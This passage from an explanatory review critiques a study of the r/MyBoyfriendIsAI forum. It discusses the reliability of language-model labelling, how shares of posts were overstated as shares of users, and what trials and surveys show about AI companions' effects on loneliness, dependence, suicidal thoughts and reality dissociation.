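Other studies suggest that both kinds of error are realistic. For *MATCHA* (2026), a dataset of Chinese social media posts about mental health, three researchers checked 200 posts without seeing the language model's answers. Of the 100 posts that the model had flagged as containing explicit evidence of a disorder, 88 did contain it. Most of the 12 false alarms were informational posts or posts by caregivers. The model had also missed 18 cases among the 100 unflagged posts, often because the writers referred to their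 own condition only indirectly. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a model could similarly flag a post about a friend's crisis by mistake or miss a vague remark about not wanting to go on.

Suicidal ideation is especially difficult to classify. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares methods for sorting posts by suicide risk, and all of them did worst on ideation, with F1 scores from 0.154 to 0.324. F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. These results probably overstate the problem for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, because the methods had to distinguish ideation from neighbouring categories such as suicidal behaviour and attempts, while Claude only had to detect whether a post mentioned it. A more powerful model would not necessarily help, as the reasoning models in the comparison, including Anthropic's Fable 5, were worse at judging severity than the small and cheap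 Claude Haiku 4.5.

Short posts are also harder to classify. In *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), models misclassified posts from Reddit's r/SuicideWatch more often when the posts were short or lacked context. Many posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI consist of a few words and a picture, which Claude couldn't see.

The moderate agreement between Claude and GPT-5-nano doesn't show how large these errors are, and even much higher agreement might not. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, warns that a model can agree reasonably well with human coders and still use a label systematically too often or too rarely. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly notes that errors in model-made labels can bias the estimates researchers derive from them,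 even when accuracy and agreement are high.

The best remedy is to have people label some of the posts and use those labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest does this when a language model estimates how often users see prohibited content. The paper's rule of thumb is to correct the result once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For a share of 1.7%, that is a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, or two to three posts out of 1,506. One person could read the entire r/MyBoyfriendIsAI sample in about 25 hours, at a minute per post.

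A confidence interval would not solve the problem, because it covers only the chance variation in a random sample, and Reddit's ranking does not produce a random sample. For 26 posts out of 1,506, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 2.5%. The error rates assumed above give true shares of 0.8% and 3.4%, both outside that interval.

### How posts became users

"My Boyfriend is AI" is usually more careful in its detailed results than in its overview. The overview bases its claim that companions "primarily serve those without human relationships" on the 72.1% of posts whose writers were single or mentioned no partner, but the claim doesn't follow. The overview also describes the posts that report more than six months of use as "the majority of users". They are a majority of the posts that gave a duration, but only 29.9% of all posts.

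Press coverage went further. The summary of *MIT studies AI romantic bonds in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI group* (Çıtak, 2025) states that 72.1% "report no human partner" and "only 4.1% told partners". The first claim treats posts that don't mention a human partner as reports of not having one. The second suggests that almost everyone with a partner hides their AI companion from them. However, 4.1% of all posts described open use alongside a human relationship and 0.7% described secret use, so about 85% of the posts in these two groups described open use.

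Williams wrote in MIT Technology Review that "many of the people in the subreddit" had formed their relationships unintentionally. The study found such accounts in 10.2% of the posts it analyzed, or about 154, so they came from at most about 154 of the forum's more than 27,000 members.

Inferring percentages of people from percentages of posts is even riskier for suicidal ideation. A post can mention suicidal thoughts because the writer has them now, had them years ago, or is worried about someone else. The researchers also state that their design can't establish whether AI use caused any of the reported benefits or harms, so the cause is uncertain even when writers describe their own experience.

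### Are the risks concentrated among vulnerable people?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues claim that the risks "concentrate among vulnerable populations," but they don't break down the harm labels by any measure of vulnerability. To support the claim, they would have to identify vulnerable users independently of the harm, then show that harm is more common among them than among other users. For example, it would be evidence of concentration if 20% of posts by people with a prior mental health condition showed dependence and only 5% of other posts did.

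The researchers' argument is also partly circular. Claude's risk ratings are based on signs of harm in the posts, and the researchers then observe that "high-risk users often expressed intense emotional dependency". If dependence is one of the reasons for rating a user high-risk, the observation can't show that already vulnerable people are more likely to become dependent.

Counting the posts that mention a mental health condition would help only a little. People who write openly about a diagnosis may also be more willing to write about dependence, so the two would be linked even if the diagnosis had no effect on dependence. Such posts can also describe benefits, as the one by the user with borderline personality disorder does. The claim may still be true, but testing it requires information about people's mental health before they started using a companion.

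## What studies of other designs found about the same effects

The forum study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI companions cause the benefits and harms that people describe. Randomized trials are better suited to this because they assign people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else, which leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start. Researchers have run several on loneliness. The evidence on dependence and withdrawal is mostly correlational, and the evidence on suicidal thoughts and reality dissociation comes from what people write or tell researchers.

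### Loneliness

Experiments support the forum accounts of reduced loneliness, at least over short periods. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after a single session. Chatting with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a second experiment, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. A third compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a very basic chatbot. How well the chatbot conversed affected loneliness, but feeling heard had a larger effect. This fits the forum posts that praise companions for listening without judgment.

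The experiments measured momentary loneliness, however. De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review of the field, that people felt less lonely after each conversation during the week, but that this benefit didn't accumulate from one session to the next.

Longer trials have mostly found less benefit. In one, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), first-year students each texted a chatbot, texted a student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did. But after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, even though the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners. De Freitas, whose own experiments were more favourable to chatbots, points out that the human pairs had met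 briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. That possible lack of memory makes the trial harder to compare with r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where some members go to great lengths to preserve a companion's memory.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. It found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends, but this is only a correlation because the study didn't randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The trial could also have missed a modest effect, since a simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people will often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard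 deviations.

A much larger trial, by MIT and OpenAI in 2025, shares several authors with the forum study, including Pataranutaporn, Maes and Liu. Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones. Voice at first seemed better than text at easing loneliness, but its advantage shrank at high levels of use.

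As De Freitas notes, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left people more or less lonely than they would have been without it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also met more people in person, but its general wellbeing didn't improve significantly.

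This trial mostly tested the effects of giving up a productivity tool, not a companion. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants became more sociable because they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. Losing a companion is a different experience, as the grief on the forum shows. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed.

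In one longer trial, college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university, according to De Freitas, who co-authored the trial. Companies that make general assistants or romance apps may have quite different aims from the designers of a wellness app. It is also easier to show a benefit over receiving nothing than over contact with another person, or even word games.

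These results conflict with the forum accounts less than they seem to. A companion can relieve a person's loneliness for an evening without changing their overall loneliness two weeks later, and a forum post about that relief would still be true. The users also differ, since trials give chatbots to people who may not want one, while r/MyBoyfriendIsAI consists largely of people who found a companion they liked and kept it. If companions help a minority of people a great deal, those people will make up most of the forum, but the average effect in a trial will still be small.

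### Dependence and withdrawal from people

The MIT and OpenAI trial also measured emotional dependence, problematic use and how much participants socialized. Again, the randomized results compare types of conversation. OpenAI reports that, compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones tended to lower dependence and non-personal ones tended to increase it, especially with heavy use. This is surprising if dependence grows out of intimacy. Perhaps people who consult a chatbot about every small decision also come to rely on it, though in a different way from people who love it.

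The trial did not randomize how long participants chatted. Its best-known result is that those who chose to spend more time each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, is wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. OpenAI also describes the links with extended use as correlations, not causal effects.

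The main alternative explanation is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and that AI companions have no effect on anyone. If half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a companion, a survey would find that 100 of the 180 users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). Even if companions cured the loneliness of 25 users, 42% of users would still be lonely, so loneliness would still be more common among users than non-users.

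Reverse causation is a problem for surveys that compare companion users' wellbeing at a single point in time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25), and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more about themselves. But people with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to confide in it, as reverse causation would predict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

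The result on self-disclosure is less certain than the one on companionship. It was clear when the researchers counted as companionship users only the 11.8% of participants who named companionship as their main purpose. When they instead classified people's descriptions of their chatbot relationships, about half of the sample counted as companionship users, and the extra gap for those who disclosed more was no longer statistically significant. Overall, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey data. This is roughly the opposite of what the MIT and OpenAI trial found, and may be because many people use Character.AI for entertainment.

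Following the same people over time reduces the problem of reverse causation but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers controlled for wellbeing at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person. The researchers interpret this as displacement, with chatbots taking up time that would have gone to people.

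It is uncertain whether chatbot use or the loss of contact came first, because the survey measured in-person contact only at the end. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might have lost touch with friends and then turned to a chatbot. The estimated effect through lost contact was also tiny, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of engagement. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but adjustment cannot fully make up for the missing data.

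Their study does support the forum accounts of unintended relationships. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later. However, fewer than 4% of those still using chatbots described them as romantic or intimate partners, so the results may not apply to a forum where most members do.

A third team, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* says the results show that increased chatbot use made people lonelier, which is too strong a claim for an observational study. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes Folk and Dunn urging caution because their analyses were exploratory.

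For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI as young adults. Participants reported better wellbeing and social skills, and some felt more confident about waiting for a human partner who would treat them well. They also described the relationship as a drug they couldn't quit, and became less interested in romance with people. Forum users report the same mixture of benefits and harms, and some also praise a companion for raising their standards. With 16 volunteers and no comparison group, the study can't show how common these effects are.

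The type of product may matter for dependence. De Freitas describes surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to the assistant than to any of the people they rated. The forum's members mostly use ChatGPT, yet many write about it the way Replika users write about their companions. Because these members are unusual among ChatGPT users, an average across all ChatGPT users probably understates how attached they are.

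Evidence is mixed for Pataranutaporn and colleagues' claim that risks concentrate among vulnerable people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people with a stronger tendency towards attachment, and those who viewed the AI as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects, according to OpenAI. But Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between people with small and large social networks in how companionship use was linked to wellbeing, although those with small networks were more likely to use a companion.

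### Suicidal thoughts

Other people have reported a benefit similar to that of the forum user who relied on a companion for suicide prevention. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) wrote that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. According to De Freitas, the 30 volunteered this in answer to open-ended questions about outcomes, so others might have agreed if the researchers had asked directly. The 30 were also more likely to be depressed than the other students. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and the survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these students would have recovered without Replika.

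Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, found a more worrying pattern. They collected posts from 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after each user first wrote in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who discussed chatbots like ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants like Alexa, and people who had posted about neither.

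A direct comparison between these groups would be unfair if Replika users were already more distressed. The researchers therefore used propensity scores, which estimate from a person's observed characteristics how likely that person was to be a Replika user. They sorted people into layers with similar scores and compared them within each layer. A second step, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected everyone:

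effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, comparison group)

For example, suppose suicidal language rose from 2% to 3% of posts among Replika users and from 2% to 2.5% in the comparison group. The estimated effect would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points.

Language about suicidal thoughts, depression, loneliness, grief and other people increased among Replika users relative to the comparison groups. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation because lasting differences between people can't explain it, though a change in someone's life could. For example, a divorce might lead a person both to try Replika and to write about despair, and matching on earlier behaviour could miss the divorce if it happened shortly before the first Replika post.

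The date of someone's first post also doesn't reliably show when they began using Replika. Some people may have used it happily for months and come to the forum only when something went wrong. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, a month into the period Yuan and colleagues drew their users from, and that may have caused some of the added grief. Joining a forum where others write openly about loneliness could also make people more willing to write about their own.

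The two studies needn't contradict each other. A companion could prevent some crises even if its users as a group become more distressed, or more open about distress they already had. Neither study measured suicide attempts or deaths.

Public posts may understate how often suicidal thoughts come up, because people probably tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post on Reddit. In the Character.AI chats that Zhang and colleagues analysed, suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% of the conversations with high self-disclosure, compared with 1.7% of posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. However, the first figure covers only the most personal conversations, and some of the suicidal thoughts may have belonged to fictional characters, since dark role-play is common on Character.AI.

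### Reality dissociation

No trial discussed here tested whether companions make people lose touch with reality. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, four of the 16 participants suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. This resembles what the forum study calls reality dissociation. It shows that some users expect more of a companion than the software can deliver, but it isn't necessarily a symptom of illness, since many healthy people expect to meet loved ones after death.

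OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their chats. It estimated that about 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The forum study's figure for reality dissociation, 4.6% of posts, is about 66 times OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania, but the ratio doesn't measure the added risk to people with AI companions because one figure is a share of posts and the other a share of users.

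OpenAI's percentage is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that week, while the forum's is a share of popular posts, nearly all of them from people interested in AI relationships. The categories also differ. OpenAI was looking for signs of a mental health emergency, while the forum label could apply to a user who seemed confused about whether a companion had a will of its own.

The time periods also differ. A forum post can describe something that happened months ago, but OpenAI's estimate covers a single week. Assuming a stable set of users, the share showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to about 3.6% (52 times as high), if different people did each week.
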